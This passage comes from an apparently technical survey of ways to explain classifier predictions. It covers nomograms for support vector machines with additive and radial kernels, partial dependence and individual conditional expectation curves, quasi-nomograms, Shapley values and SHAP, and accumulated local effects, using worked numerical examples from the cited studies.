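The constant is easy to overlook because it has no scale of its own. In Cho and colleagues' imaginary example chart, smoking adds 0.46 and a systolic blood pressure of 170 adds 0.63. The chart gives a probability of 0.86 for the total of 1.09, but the sigmoid of 1.09 is only 0.75. The chart must therefore include a constant of about 0.73, which is missing from the text.

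### Calibrating the distance

Training sets the position of the boundary but gives the scores no natural unit, so the probability scale depends entirely on A and B. Cho and colleagues estimated them with cross-validation, which scores each case using a machine trained on other cases. This is needed because training pushes the training cases out of the margin, as it did with Dhar and Cherkassky's handwritten digits. A curve fitted to the scores of those cases would be too steep, and the chart would give overconfident probabilities.

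The chart and the machine can also give a case different classes. In the example, a case on the boundary has a score of 0 and log odds of 0.1, or a probability of 52.5%. The machine classifies a case with a score of −0.03 as negative, but the chart gives it a 51% probability of being positive.

Using a single slope also means assuming that each unit of distance adds the same amount of evidence everywhere. Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues (2021), in *The partial response SVM*, checked probabilities calibrated in this way on two public data sets, covering diabetes among Pima women and German credit applicants. They used the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which groups cases by predicted probability and compares the predictions with the actual outcomes. The mismatch was larger than chance would explain on both data sets (p = 0.0009 and p = 0.007). A bad fit doesn't change the ranking of patients,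 because the curve always rises with the score, but it makes the percentages at the bottom of the chart unreliable.

Checking the signs is important when programming the method. Nguyen (2012), in *Feature Selection with Ranking Support Vector Machine Visualization*, writes the logistic curve without the usual minus sign and swaps the roles of A and B. The probabilities are the same, but every effect function has the opposite sign. Input 1 in the example would get −1.60, and a reader used to other nomograms would misread it as evidence against the positive class.

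### Why the radial kernel does not split

Analysts often prefer the radial basis function kernel, or radial kernel for short, because it allows almost any shape of boundary:

K(x, z) = exp(−γ Σₖ (xₖ − zₖ)²)

The kernel's value is 1 for two identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The parameter γ controls how fast it falls. A small γ makes the kernel wide, so even distant cases count as similar.

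The exponential of a sum is a product, so the kernel multiplies the similarities on the separate inputs. Suppose a new case's similarity to a support vector on input 1 drops from 0.9 to 0.5. If their similarity on input 2 is 0.9, the kernel drops from 0.81 to 0.45, a change of 0.36. If their similarity on input 2 is 0.1, the kernel drops from 0.09 to 0.05, a change of 0.04. The effect of input 1 on the kernel therefore depends on all the other inputs.

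Taking logarithms doesn't help here as it did with naive Bayes, where it turned a product into a sum. A support vector machine adds up many such products, some with positive and some with negative weights, and the logarithm of a sum can't be split into separate terms.

Polynomial kernels have the same problem in a milder form. Multiplying out (x₁z₁ + x₂z₂ + 1)² produces the term 2x₁z₁x₂z₂, which involves both inputs. A kernel of degree two never combines more than two inputs in one term.

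### Curves and pairs of inputs

Jakulin described the group's answer in the blog post *Nomograms*. They extended the chart to generalized additive models, which add up curves instead of straight lines, and they included interactions. One chart in the post shows a nonlinear model that predicts whether a sick horse will survive. The risk of death rises steeply as soon as the horse's temperature moves away from 38°C or its pulse from 50 beats per minute, in either direction, which a single coefficient for pulse could not express.

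According to Jakulin and colleagues, the number of dimensions the picture needs depends on the kernel, not on the number of inputs. If the kernel compares cases on one input at a time, a curve for each input is enough. If it also compares them on pairs of inputs, each pair needs a surface.

An interaction between two inputs forms a surface, which a nomogram can't show directly. Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues (2016) point out in *Explaining Support Vector Machines* that the 2005 charts could show an interaction only after the analyst had divided one of the two inputs into categories. For age and blood pressure, one might draw separate blood pressure curves for patients under 50, from 50 to 65, and over 65. The predicted risk on the chart could then jump when a patient turned 50, although the machine's own prediction changes smoothly with age.

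The usual radial kernel doesn't fit a nomogram even when pairs of inputs are allowed, because it combines all the inputs in a single product. *On Integrating Information Visualization Techniques into Data Mining* (2015) reproduces a nomogram with curves for the public ionosphere data set and labels it as a support vector machine with an "RBF basis". The label presumably means that the machine applies radial functions to single inputs or to pairs, since the chart can be exact only in that case.

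### Adding up one-input kernels

In *Nonlinear support vector machine visualization for risk factor analysis using nomograms* (2008), Cho and several of the same colleagues replaced the radial kernel with one that splits by design. They called it the localized radial basis function kernel, and Nguyen gives its formula:

K(x, z) = Σₖ exp(−γ(xₖ − zₖ)²)

The kernel adds the one-input similarities instead of multiplying them. If the similarity on input 1 drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the kernel's value falls by 0.4, whatever the other inputs are. Each input therefore gets its own curve on the nomogram.

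On public data sets for breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease, the new kernel predicted about as well as the radial one. It was less sensitive to inputs that carried only noise, because it adds a term for each input and a noisy input distorts only its own term. The radial kernel multiplies the terms, so one noisy input distorts the whole similarity between two cases. However, the new kernel's accuracy fell more when the researchers removed important inputs.

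*Support Vector Machines for Additive Models* (2010) generalises the idea. An analyst can choose a different kernel for each input or group of inputs, such as a polynomial kernel for one and a radial kernel for another, and add them together. Standard software can train the machine, and the result is always additive.

The guarantee is also a limitation, because an additive machine can't solve exclusive-or. Its score has the form g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂), so the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as those for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both sums equal g₁(0) + g₁(1) + g₂(0) + g₂(1). Whatever curves the machine learns, the first two scores therefore can't both be negative while the other two are positive, as exclusive-or requires.

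Van Belle and Lisboa, in *White box radial basis function classifiers with component selection* (2014), considered sums of single-input effects too restrictive for this reason. They trained machines with a kernel that averages two-input radial kernels over all pairs of inputs, then used a second, linear machine to discard the effects that added little. They measured performance by the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. On an exclusive-or problem with ten inputs, the area rose from 0.947 with the ordinary radial kernel to 0.997 with their method. It stayed at 0.826 on the Pima diabetes data and fell slightly, from 0.996 to 0.990, on breast cancer data. Leaving out interactions among three or more inputs evidently had little effect on performance on the two medical datasets.

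Curves may not improve accuracy much over straight lines either. Nguyen trained both kinds of machine to rank medical articles by relevance, using 25 inputs. After removing inputs with short lines, the linear kernel reached 75.4% accuracy with 13 inputs and the localised radial kernel 76.3% with 17. Seven inputs had lines of length zero on the linear chart. These inputs were constant across all the articles for the one search query in the test, so the machine could not learn from them. Nguyen called them noisy, but they could matter for another query.

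### Predicting diabetic kidney disease

Cho and colleagues used a nomogram in their study of diabetic nephropathy, or kidney damage caused by diabetes. They had hospital records of 4,321 adults in Seoul, but patients came irregularly and seldom took every test. Only 292 had enough data, and 33 of these developed the disease. They summarised each of 20 tests with nine numbers, such as the average, highest value and slope over time. Adding four basic facts about each patient made 184 inputs.

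They used the nomogram to choose among the 184 inputs. They trained a support vector machine with a linear kernel, removed the input with the shortest line, and repeated this until no inputs were left. The area under the curve was 0.675 with all 184 inputs and peaked at 0.969 with 39. The best logistic regression reached 0.879 with 76 inputs.

Two other selection methods chose the same 39 inputs, but their agreement adds limited support because both are closely related to line length. One moved each input across its range while holding the others at their averages, which for a linear kernel measures the length of the input's line. The other ranked inputs by weight, which gives the same order if all the inputs have the same range. The figure of 0.969 is probably too high. Cho and colleagues scored each patient with a machine trained on the others, but they chose 39 inputs because that number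 gave the best result on the same 292 people, and they had no separate group to test it on.

The probability scale was important because the results depended heavily on the cut-off. With the usual cut-off of 50%, the machine identified only 12 of the 33 patients who became ill. Cho and colleagues lowered the cut-off to between 12% and 13%, the share of patients in the training data who had the disease. The machine then identified 32 of the 33, but it also wrongly flagged about 46 of the 259 others.

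Some of the lines contradicted medical belief. Higher average systolic blood pressure and higher average body mass index both lowered the predicted risk. Cho and colleagues noted that neither average differed significantly between the two groups of patients, and suggested that some inputs may matter only in combination with others. This is likely, given how they summarised the tests. Suppose a patient's highest reading has a weight of 3 and the average reading has a weight of −2. If every reading rises by one unit, the score rises by 1, even though the line for the average slopes down. That line shows the effect of raising the average while the highest reading stays the same, which physicians seldom want to know.

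Treatment could also have contributed, since patients with high blood pressure may have been taking drugs that protect the kidneys, and the data did not include medication. The nomogram represented the support vector machine exactly, but it would have been a mistake to read it as advice about blood pressure.

### Colours for pairs and a remainder

Van Belle and colleagues kept the usual kernels and changed the drawing. They expand the trained machine's score and sort the terms by how many inputs each one involves:

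f(x) = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + remainder

Each one-input term becomes a coloured bar, and each two-input term becomes a coloured square with one input along each side. The reader finds the colour for a patient's values, converts it to points with a legend, and adds up the points. Colour can show an effect that rises and falls without making the scale double back, and interactions no longer need categories. If Možina and colleagues were right that people judge positions along a line best, readers lose some precision with colour.

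The remainder contains every term with three or more inputs. It is zero for a linear kernel, for a polynomial of degree two, and for any machine with only two inputs. For the radial kernel, it depends on the width. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, give a compact formula that amounts to the same split apart from constants. It subtracts 1 from the similarity on each input and multiplies the results. With three inputs, the terms for one support vector might look like this:

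| | Wide kernel | Narrow kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Similarities on the three inputs | 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Constant | 1 | 1 |
| One-input terms | −0.06 | −2.4 |
| Two-input terms | 0.0011 | 1.91 |
| Remainder | −0.000006 | −0.504 |
| Kernel (the sum of the four) | 0.9411 | 0.006 |

With a wide kernel, all the similarities are close to 1, so the products soon become negligible. When the kernel is narrow, the terms are far larger than the kernel's value and nearly cancel. Leaving out the remainder of −0.504 then gives 0.51, far from the correct value of 0.006.

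Van Belle and colleagues therefore check the remainder before interpreting a chart. They plot the chart's score against the machine's score for every case, and they compare the range of the remainder with the ranges of the other terms. They also count how often the chart and the machine assign the same class:

| Data | Kernel | Machine's accuracy on test cases | Same class from chart and machine |
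|---|---|---|---|
| Two circles | Radial, γ = 2 | 100% | 41% |
| Two circles | Radial, γ = 1/128 | 100% | 100% |
| Checkerboard | Radial, γ = 1/16 | 91% | 56% |
| Checkerboard | Polynomial, degree 4 | 96% | 99% |
| Iris flowers | Radial, γ = 1/32 | 96% | 98% |
| Pima diabetes | Radial, γ = 1/128 | 78% | 100% |

These agreement figures are for training cases, though on the iris data the chart also gave the same class as the machine for all 50 test cases. When one class is much more common, a chart that always predicts it can match the machine on most cases, so the plot of the two scores is the stricter check.

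The two classes form circles, one inside the other, and a third input is irrelevant. With the narrow kernel, the machine classified perfectly, but the chart did worse than random guessing. The remainder had a correlation of −0.993 with the interaction between the two relevant inputs, so it mostly cancelled that interaction, which the chart displayed. With the wide kernel, the chart's scores were almost identical to the machine's.

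The regularisation constant, C, matters as well as the kernel's width. C is the upper limit on a support vector's weight, and large weights can turn small leftovers into a large remainder. The checkerboard machine's radial kernel was fairly wide, but its C was 100,000, compared with 1 in the Pima machine.

### Reading the coloured chart

On the Pima data, the squares for interactions were nearly white, so a physician could read the chart almost like an ordinary nomogram. Blood pressure and skin thickness had weaker effects than the other five inputs, which agrees with several other methods of selecting inputs.

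The credit data were harder to interpret. Van Belle and colleagues reduced the credit model to three inputs: the applicant's account balance, the length of the loan and the amount. The bar for length shows that a longer loan lowers the applicant's score. But for someone with a high balance who wants to borrow 10,000, extending the loan from 35 to 50 months also changes two interactions involving length. The score falls by 0.84 on the bar but rises by 0.73 and 0.89 from the interactions, so the longer loan makes this applicant look safer by 0.78 points, the opposite of what the bar alone suggests.

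The split of an input's effect between bars and squares is also partly arbitrary. A bar might show the score rising by 2 for every unit of an input, while a square containing that input shows the score falling by 2 for every unit, whatever the other input is, so the two cancel out. Van Belle and colleagues therefore warn that a large effect on the chart may be unimportant, and they recommend looking at all the terms containing an input together. As on an ordinary nomogram, an outlier can also make an input look more important than it is.

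They compared the credit chart with a standard nomogram for a logistic regression that included interactions. Drawing the standard nomogram required cutting the length and amount into categories, which turned the chart into a list of combinations. The regression was 77% accurate on the test cases, and the support vector machine was 76% accurate. For these three inputs, the benefit came more clearly from the coloured display than from the more flexible model.

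The number of squares grows quickly with the number of inputs, which makes the charts impractical for many data sets. Seven inputs need 7 bars and 21 squares, and the 39 inputs in the kidney study would need 39 bars and 741 squares. Van Belle and colleagues call this growth exponential, but it is closer to quadratic.

### Choosing settings that give a readable chart

Many settings of a support vector machine can have nearly the same accuracy, as the two circles show. Software usually picks the one with the highest cross-validation score, even if others score almost as well. Van Belle and colleagues recommend choosing, among equally accurate settings, one whose model can be drawn, which usually means a wider kernel or a polynomial of lower degree. For the circles, they accepted any setting with at least 95% of the best cross-validation performance and took the widest kernel among them.

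This is good advice, but 95% of the best is a generous definition of "equally accurate". If the best setting is right 90% of the time, one that is right 85.5% of the time would also qualify, and an analyst should decide whether a readable chart is worth the extra errors. Khatami and Schultz make a related argument that people should be able to override the automatic choice. The setting with the best cross-validation result may not be the best on new data, so someone may have a legitimate reason to prefer another.

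Sometimes no kernel setting gives both good predictions and a faithful chart. On a "Swiss roll", in which two classes wind around each other in a spiral, only a narrow kernel predicted well, and its remainder was too large to ignore. The third input was irrelevant, however, and removing it would make the chart exact because only two inputs would remain. On the checkerboard, no setting of the radial kernel gave a faithful chart, but a polynomial kernel did, and it was also more accurate.

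Even a faithful chart describes only the machine the analyst chose. For the two circles, the wide radial kernel produced a chart with a strong interaction between the two relevant inputs. A polynomial of degree two was just as accurate, and its chart needed no interaction. The second chart is closer to how the data arose, since a point's distance from the centre depends on x₁² + x₂², which is a sum of one-input terms. An analyst could not have learned this from the first chart alone, but can easily draw charts for two or three equally accurate machines to see which effects they share.

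### Partial responses

Walters and colleagues start from an ordinary trained support vector machine and measure its response around a typical case, with every input at its median. They vary one input at a time, then two together. Suppose the log odds are 0.2 at the median, 0.9 after raising only input 1, 0.5 after raising only input 2, and 1.6 after raising both. The response to input 1 is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the response to input 2 is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The interaction is the remainder, 1.6 − 0.2 − 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

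Walters and colleagues describe this step as identical to the earlier expansion, but for a radial kernel it generally gives different curves. The 2016 method in effect treats a support vector as matching the new case perfectly on every input left out of a term, while the partial response uses the support vector's actual similarity to the median case on those inputs. If that similarity is 0.5 on input 2, the support vector contributes half as much to the curve for input 1 as it would under the 2016 method. The newer curves are easier to interpret because each one shows the predictions the machine would make for a patient who is typical on every other input. The constant, curves and interactions also add up to the exact prediction for any case that differs from the median in at most two inputs.

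Most patients differ in more than two variables, so Walters and colleagues add a second step. They use the responses as inputs to a logistic regression with a Lasso penalty, which pushes small coefficients to exactly zero. The regression keeps the useful responses and gives each its own weight. A nomogram can show this new model in full, but the model no longer makes the same predictions as the original machine.

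On the Pima data, the new model needed 7 terms, compared with 28 in the 2016 chart. Its area under the curve was 0.806, against 0.801 for the original machine, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. On the credit data, it kept 18 terms, compared with 21, so the chart was hardly simpler. The new model's probabilities matched the outcomes better than the original machine's on both data sets, though on the Pima data the mismatch was still slightly more than chance would explain.

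The first step does not depend on kernels. *The Partial Response Network* (2019) had already applied it to a neural network, measuring the log odds around the median in the same way.

### Newer ways to split a model

In *rmlnomogram*, Sufriyana and Su (2025) presented software that draws a nomogram for any machine learning model. The software uses the model's predictions for every combination of input values, so it doesn't have to ignore interactions. But the number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 1,024 for ten yes-or-no inputs. The package also allows at most one numerical input, according to CRAN's *Construct Explainable Nomogram for a Machine Learning Model*, and the Pima data have seven.

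Mohammadi and colleagues use their formula to explain one prediction at a time. They calculate Shapley values, which come from game theory and here divide each interaction equally among the inputs involved. For the narrow kernel in the table above, each of the three inputs would get a third of the remainder of −0.504. The values add up exactly to the prediction minus a constant. Their program can process 1,000 inputs in the time that a brute-force calculation needs for about 20. The values hold for only one patient, so a reader can't use them as a scale for the next. The method also removes an input by setting its similarity to 1 for every support vector. For blood pressure, this would mean that the patient's reading matched that of every support vector, which is impossible unless the support vectors all have the same reading.

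Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas (2026), in *Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels*, measure how much of a machine's structure involves interactions. Their kernels make the score, apart from the constant b, a finite sum of standard polynomial terms. Each term involves a known set of inputs, and its share of the total is its squared coefficient divided by the sum of all the squared coefficients. For example, if two one-input terms have coefficients 2 and 1, a two-input term has 1 and a three-input term has 0.5, the squares are 4, 1, 1 and 0.25. Single inputs then account for 80% of the total, the pair for 16% and the triple for 4%.

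In four artificial problems, they found machines with matched accuracy but very different shares. Before drawing a chart of bars and squares, an analyst could use the shares to judge how much it would leave out. A summary like this is necessary because six inputs, with polynomials up to degree five in each, give 46,656 coefficients. The summary isn't available for the ordinary radial kernel. The shares also describe the function's size over an idealised spread of independent inputs. If real patients cluster where the three-input term is large, that term could decide the class of many of them even with a share of 4%.

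## Drawing the effect of one input in any model

The nomograms for naive Bayes and support vector machines come from those models' formulas. If an analyst switches to a better model of a different kind, the chart no longer applies, and its users have to learn a new chart. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives this as a reason to want one method that works for every classifier. Such a method can change a model's inputs and record its outputs, but it can't use the model's internal workings.

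### Partial dependence

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced the partial dependence plot together with gradient boosting, a way of building a model from many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The plot itself works for any model. To draw the curve for age in a model of heart attacks, a program does the following:

1. It sets every patient's age to 30 and leaves their other inputs alone.
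2. It runs all the altered cases through the model and averages the predictions. The average is the height of the curve at 30.
3. It repeats this for 31, 32 and so on.

In symbols, the height at value v is

PD(v) = (1/N) Σᵢ f(v, oᵢ)

where N is the number of cases and oᵢ stands for the other inputs of case i.

If the model is additive, the averaging changes only the constant, so the curve shows the same effect function as a nomogram. Friedman drew such curves for a model that predicted the incomes of 9,409 shoppers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each tree in the model split only once, so no inputs could interact and the plots described the model completely. Predicted income peaked between ages 45 and 54.

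For inputs that interact, Friedman varied two at a time and drew a surface, which can show an interaction that two separate curves can't. For example, a model of the titanium in 13,317 garnets depended strongly on gallium and zirconium, but hardly at all on either one when the other was at its lowest.

### Individual curves

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, which appeared in a journal in 2015, showed how badly the average can mislead. They generated 1,000 cases from the formula

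y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + (10x₂ if x₃ ≥ 0) + noise

with all three inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and trained boosted trees on them. The slope for x₂ is −5 when x₃ is negative and +5 otherwise. With x₁ at 0, the formula without noise gives:

| | x₂ = −1 | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ negative | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| x₃ positive | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The partial dependence plot for x₂ was almost flat, although x₂ matters more than any other input except x₃, whose plot was also flat. The flatness also depends on the mix of cases. If x₃ were positive in 70% of them, the plot for x₂ would have a slope of 2, even though the model was the same.

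They instead drew a separate line for every case, without averaging, and called each line an individual conditional expectation curve. For x₂, the lines form a large X. Friedman had already suggested drawing a few such lines for randomly chosen cases to check how well the average represented them. The new plot in effect extends this check to the whole data set.

If an input has no interactions, its lines are parallel, so an analyst can use the plot to check whether a nomogram would represent the model faithfully, provided the vertical axis is in log odds. On a probability scale, even an additive model can have lines that aren't parallel, just as men and women gain different amounts from first class on the Titanic chart. Lines that start at different heights are hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also shift them all to start from the same point.

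They tried this on the Boston house prices, using a random forest. The average curve for the age of the houses was nearly flat, but some individual lines rose and others fell. Colouring the lines showed that age tended to raise the predicted price where houses had many rooms and to lower it where they had few. Streeter had judged the share of old houses unimportant in his network because the weights on that input were weak. He used a different model, but an input's overall effect can evidently be weak because opposite effects cancel out.

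In a trial with 156 depressed patients, the average curve showed no difference between cognitive therapy and the drug paroxetine. But for individual patients, the predicted difference ranged from 3 points in favour of therapy to 3 points in favour of the drug on a standard depression scale. The model mostly predicted better results with therapy for married patients and with the drug for unmarried ones.

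A flexible model can learn an interaction from noise, so Goldstein and colleagues added a test. They fitted an additive model to the data, shuffled its errors to make 19 artificial data sets without interactions, retrained the original kind of model on each, and hid the real plot among the 19 resulting plots. A viewer who guesses has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one. Goldstein and colleagues considered the real plot clearly recognisable for the depression data, but they knew where it was. A colleague who had never seen it would have been a better judge.

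Their review of earlier work lists the methods of Rao and Potts, Tzeng, and Jakulin and colleagues as techniques tied to a particular kind of model. It describes the maps of bagged trees as applicable to many inputs, although Rao and Potts only suggested how one might extend them. It identifies the closest forerunner as a method by Plate and colleagues (2000), who plotted a neural network's predictions against each input in turn.

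### A nomogram for an arbitrary model

Individual curves show how a model behaves, but a reader can't use them to read off a prediction for a new case. In *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013) found that their general method agrees with the usual model-specific methods when the model is additive. They used this result to draw a chart for any model, which they called a quasi-nomogram because the reader has to add up the points.

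The analyst first chooses a scale F on which to add, such as log odds for a classifier. The program then draws M cases at random. For each one it sets input i to the value v and records how far the prediction moves on that scale:

gᵢ(v) ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ [F(f(xⱼ with input i set to v)) − F(f(xⱼ))]

For example, if a change raises one case's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, that case contributes 1.39. The values gᵢ(v) make up the scale for input i. To get a prediction, the reader adds the values for all the inputs to a constant c, the average of F(f(xⱼ)), and converts the total back to a probability. Apart from the use of F and the choice of cases, gᵢ is a partial dependence curve shifted so that it averages zero.

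They proved that the chart reproduces the model exactly if the model is additive on the chosen scale, meaning that F(f(x)) is a constant b plus a term hᵢ(xᵢ) for each input. Changing input i doesn't affect the other terms, so they cancel in the subtraction, and gᵢ(v) is hᵢ(v) minus the average of hᵢ. The constant c is b plus the averages of all the terms. Adding c to all the gᵢ(xᵢ) therefore restores the subtracted averages and gives F(f(x)).

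The Titanic shows this at work. They sampled every value of an input equally often, so women made up half of the sampled passengers and children another half. Calculated that way from the scores of the naive Bayes model, the values for an adult man in first class are:

| | Zero at the average person on board | Zero from equal sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Male | −0.57 | −1.16 |
| Adult | −0.05 | −0.44 |
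| First class | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| Constant | −0.74 | 0.46 |
| Total | −0.11 | −0.11 |

Both totals correspond to a 47% chance of survival. The scores on the published quasi-nomogram match the right-hand column to within 0.01. A reader who compares the two charts without knowing how zero is defined on each would wrongly conclude that being an adult matters far more in one than in the other.

For a model with interactions, the chart is an approximation, and how closely it matches the model varies greatly. Štrumbelj and Kononenko measured the root mean squared difference between the chart's predictions and the model's. For bagged trees trained on a sine wave in one input plus a straight line in another, the difference was 0.034. The chart was slightly more accurate than the trees, with an error of 0.041 against 0.048. The true relationship was additive, so any interactions the trees had learned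 were mistakes, and the averaging removed them.

Goldstein and colleagues' formula is close to the worst case for a quasi-nomogram. The scales for x₂ and x₃ would both be flat, and the chart would predict about 0 for a case whose correct value is 5. The root mean squared difference would be about 2.9, as large as the spread of the model's predictions. An analyst should therefore calculate this difference before showing anyone a quasi-nomogram.

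### Credit for 1 OR 1

Users often want to know only why a model made one particular prediction. Two general methods from 2008, one of which Kononenko helped design, addressed this by hiding one input at a time. They calculated an input's contribution as the prediction minus the average prediction over all the values that input could have had.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed with a small example why hiding one input at a time fails. A model computes x₁ OR x₂, which is 1 if at least one input is 1, and each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. When both inputs are 1, hiding x₁ changes nothing, because x₂ alone makes the answer 1, so x₁ gets a contribution of 0. For the same reason, x₂ also gets 0, so the contributions don't account for the prediction.

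They considered every subset of inputs that one might know:

| Known inputs | Average prediction | Change from knowing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.75 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.25 |

Whichever of x₁ and x₂ is revealed first adds 0.25, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders credits each input with 0.125. These credits add up to 0.25, the difference between the prediction and the 0.75 expected before either input is revealed.

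This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group among its members. With n inputs, and Δ(S) for the change from knowing the inputs in S, the credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [Δ(S with i added) − Δ(S)]

The sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain i, and s is the number of inputs in S. This is the only way to divide the credit that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total change, inputs with identical roles get equal credit, an input with no effect gets none, and when two games are added together, each input's credit is the sum of its credits in the two games.

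A quasi-nomogram of the same model, drawn directly on the probability scale, would give x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 a score of 0.25 each. Adding both scores to the constant of 0.75 gives 1.25, which is impossible for a probability. The chart counts the credit shared by the two inputs twice, while hiding one input at a time leaves it out and the Shapley value splits it between them.

However, each credit applies to only one case. For (1, 0), x₁ gets 0.375 and x₂ gets −0.125, so x₁ = 1 has no fixed score to print on a scale. Its credits in the two cases, 0.125 and 0.375, average 0.25, which is the quasi-nomogram's score. The averages always match when the inputs are sampled independently and the chart and the credits use the same scale. Shapley values are therefore related to the quasi-nomogram much as individual curves are to partial dependence.

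Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated the credits by sampling. The program picks a random order of the inputs and a random case to supply the hidden values. It reveals the inputs that come before input i, records the prediction, then reveals i and records the new prediction. Over many repetitions, the average difference between the two predictions approaches the Shapley value. Unlike an earlier version, this method does not retrain the classifier for each subset.

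### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave this line of work the name under which most people know it, SHAP, for "Shapley additive explanations". They noticed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a constant plus a contribution for each input. One was Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method. Another was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a classifier's predictions around one case. Lundberg and Lee proved that the Shapley values are the only contributions of this form that have three properties:

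- They add up to the prediction.
- An input that is absent gets zero.
- If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every subset, its contribution doesn't fall.

They also found a faster way to estimate the values, called Kernel SHAP. It hides many subsets of inputs and fits a linear regression to the resulting predictions, giving the most weight to subsets that reveal almost none or almost all of the inputs. With four inputs, a subset that reveals one or three of them has a weight of 0.25, and a subset that reveals two has 0.125. For a linear model with independent inputs, no estimation is necessary, because an input's contribution is its weight in the model multiplied by its distance from its average, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already noted. A nomogram with its zero at the average shows the same contributions.

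The proof of uniqueness does not define what it means to hide an input. Lundberg and Lee defined it as taking the average prediction among cases that share the known values. To make the calculation feasible, they then assumed that the inputs are independent, which amounts to filling in hidden values from cases that may have nothing in common with the one being explained.

The choice matters for correlated inputs. Suppose a model uses only x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy that the model ignores. The conditional average describes the information in the data, and since knowing x₂ is as good as knowing x₁, each gets half the credit. If the program instead fills in hidden values independently, the result describes the model, and x₂ gets nothing. *Shapley Values* (2025) still treats the choice as an essential point of discussion. The paper also proves a claim from the SHAP manual that one random order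 and its reverse give the exact values if no interaction involves more than two inputs. The OR example is the simplest case, since its two orders are the reverse of each other.

### Combinations that never occur

Partial dependence, individual curves, quasi-nomograms and the usual version of SHAP all combine inputs from different cases. For example, setting everyone's age to 10 creates ten-year-old pensioners, and the method then uses the model's predictions for them. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), a later version of Hooker and Mentch's paper, extends their objection from shuffling to partial dependence and individual curves.

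Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, showed how partial dependence curves can go wrong, using 200 cases in which x₂ was nearly equal to x₁ and the outcome was x₁ + x₂². The true effect of x₁ is a straight line. But to find the height of the curve at x₁ = 0.2, the calculation also uses predictions at points like (0.2, 0.95), where there are no data. The correct value there is about 1.10, but a tree that splits on x₂ might use a leaf built from cases near (0.95, 0.95) and predict about 1.85. The curve for a tree with 100 leaves was much too high at low values of x₁. Apley also trained 50 neural networks on fresh samples with some noise, and many of their curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

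Averaging only over real cases whose x₁ is near 0.2 would avoid the empty regions. Friedman considered this in 2001 and rejected it because the curve would then include the effects of correlated inputs. In Apley's example, real cases with x₁ near 0.8 also have a high x₂, so the average outcome rises by 1.2 between x₁ = 0.2 and x₁ = 0.8, although x₁ accounts for only 0.6 of that rise.

### Accumulated local effects

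Apley's solution was to average differences instead of predictions. The program cuts the range of the input into short intervals. For each real case in an interval, it moves the input to the upper end and then to the lower end, keeps everything else fixed, and subtracts one prediction from the other. It averages these differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right:

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, oᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, oᵢ)] − constant

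Here zₖ₋₁ and zₖ are the ends of interval k, the inner sum covers the nₖ cases inside it, and the outer sum covers the intervals up to v. In the example, x₂² is the same in both predictions and cancels, leaving the differences zₖ − zₖ₋₁, which add up to the correct 0.6. The resulting curves were close to the truth for the tree and the networks. They also take less computation because each case needs only two predictions. Partial dependence needs 25 times as many for a curve with 50 points.

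The method still alters cases slightly. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) count it among the methods that suffer from extrapolation, but note that an altered case is never more than one interval's width from a real one.

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compared both kinds of curve with the true ones on simulated data. In one setting the outcome was x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂ plus noise, and the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9. They drew the curves for x₁ from the 1,250 cases they had used for training:

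| Model | Mean squared error, partial dependence | Mean squared error, accumulated local effects |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.28 | 0.016 |
| Smooth curves and surfaces | 0.005 | 0.002 |

The objection is therefore serious for trees but much less so for a smooth model of roughly the right form, which can extrapolate sensibly. More data helped the trees' partial dependence curve only a little. When Heiß and colleagues drew the curves from held-out cases, increasing the data from 1,250 to 10,000 cases lowered the error of partial dependence from 0.30 to 0.18, while the error of accumulated local effects fell from 0.047 to 0.005.

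Accumulated local effects need more data than partial dependence because each interval uses only the cases inside it. With 1,250 cases, drawing the curve from the 250 held-out cases instead of the training set nearly tripled its error, while the partial dependence curve hardly changed. Heiß and colleagues recommend using the training data, or cross-validation if the model may have overfitted. Some analysts hold cases back for fear that a model will look better on data it has seen, but the study found no sign that using the training data distorted either curve.

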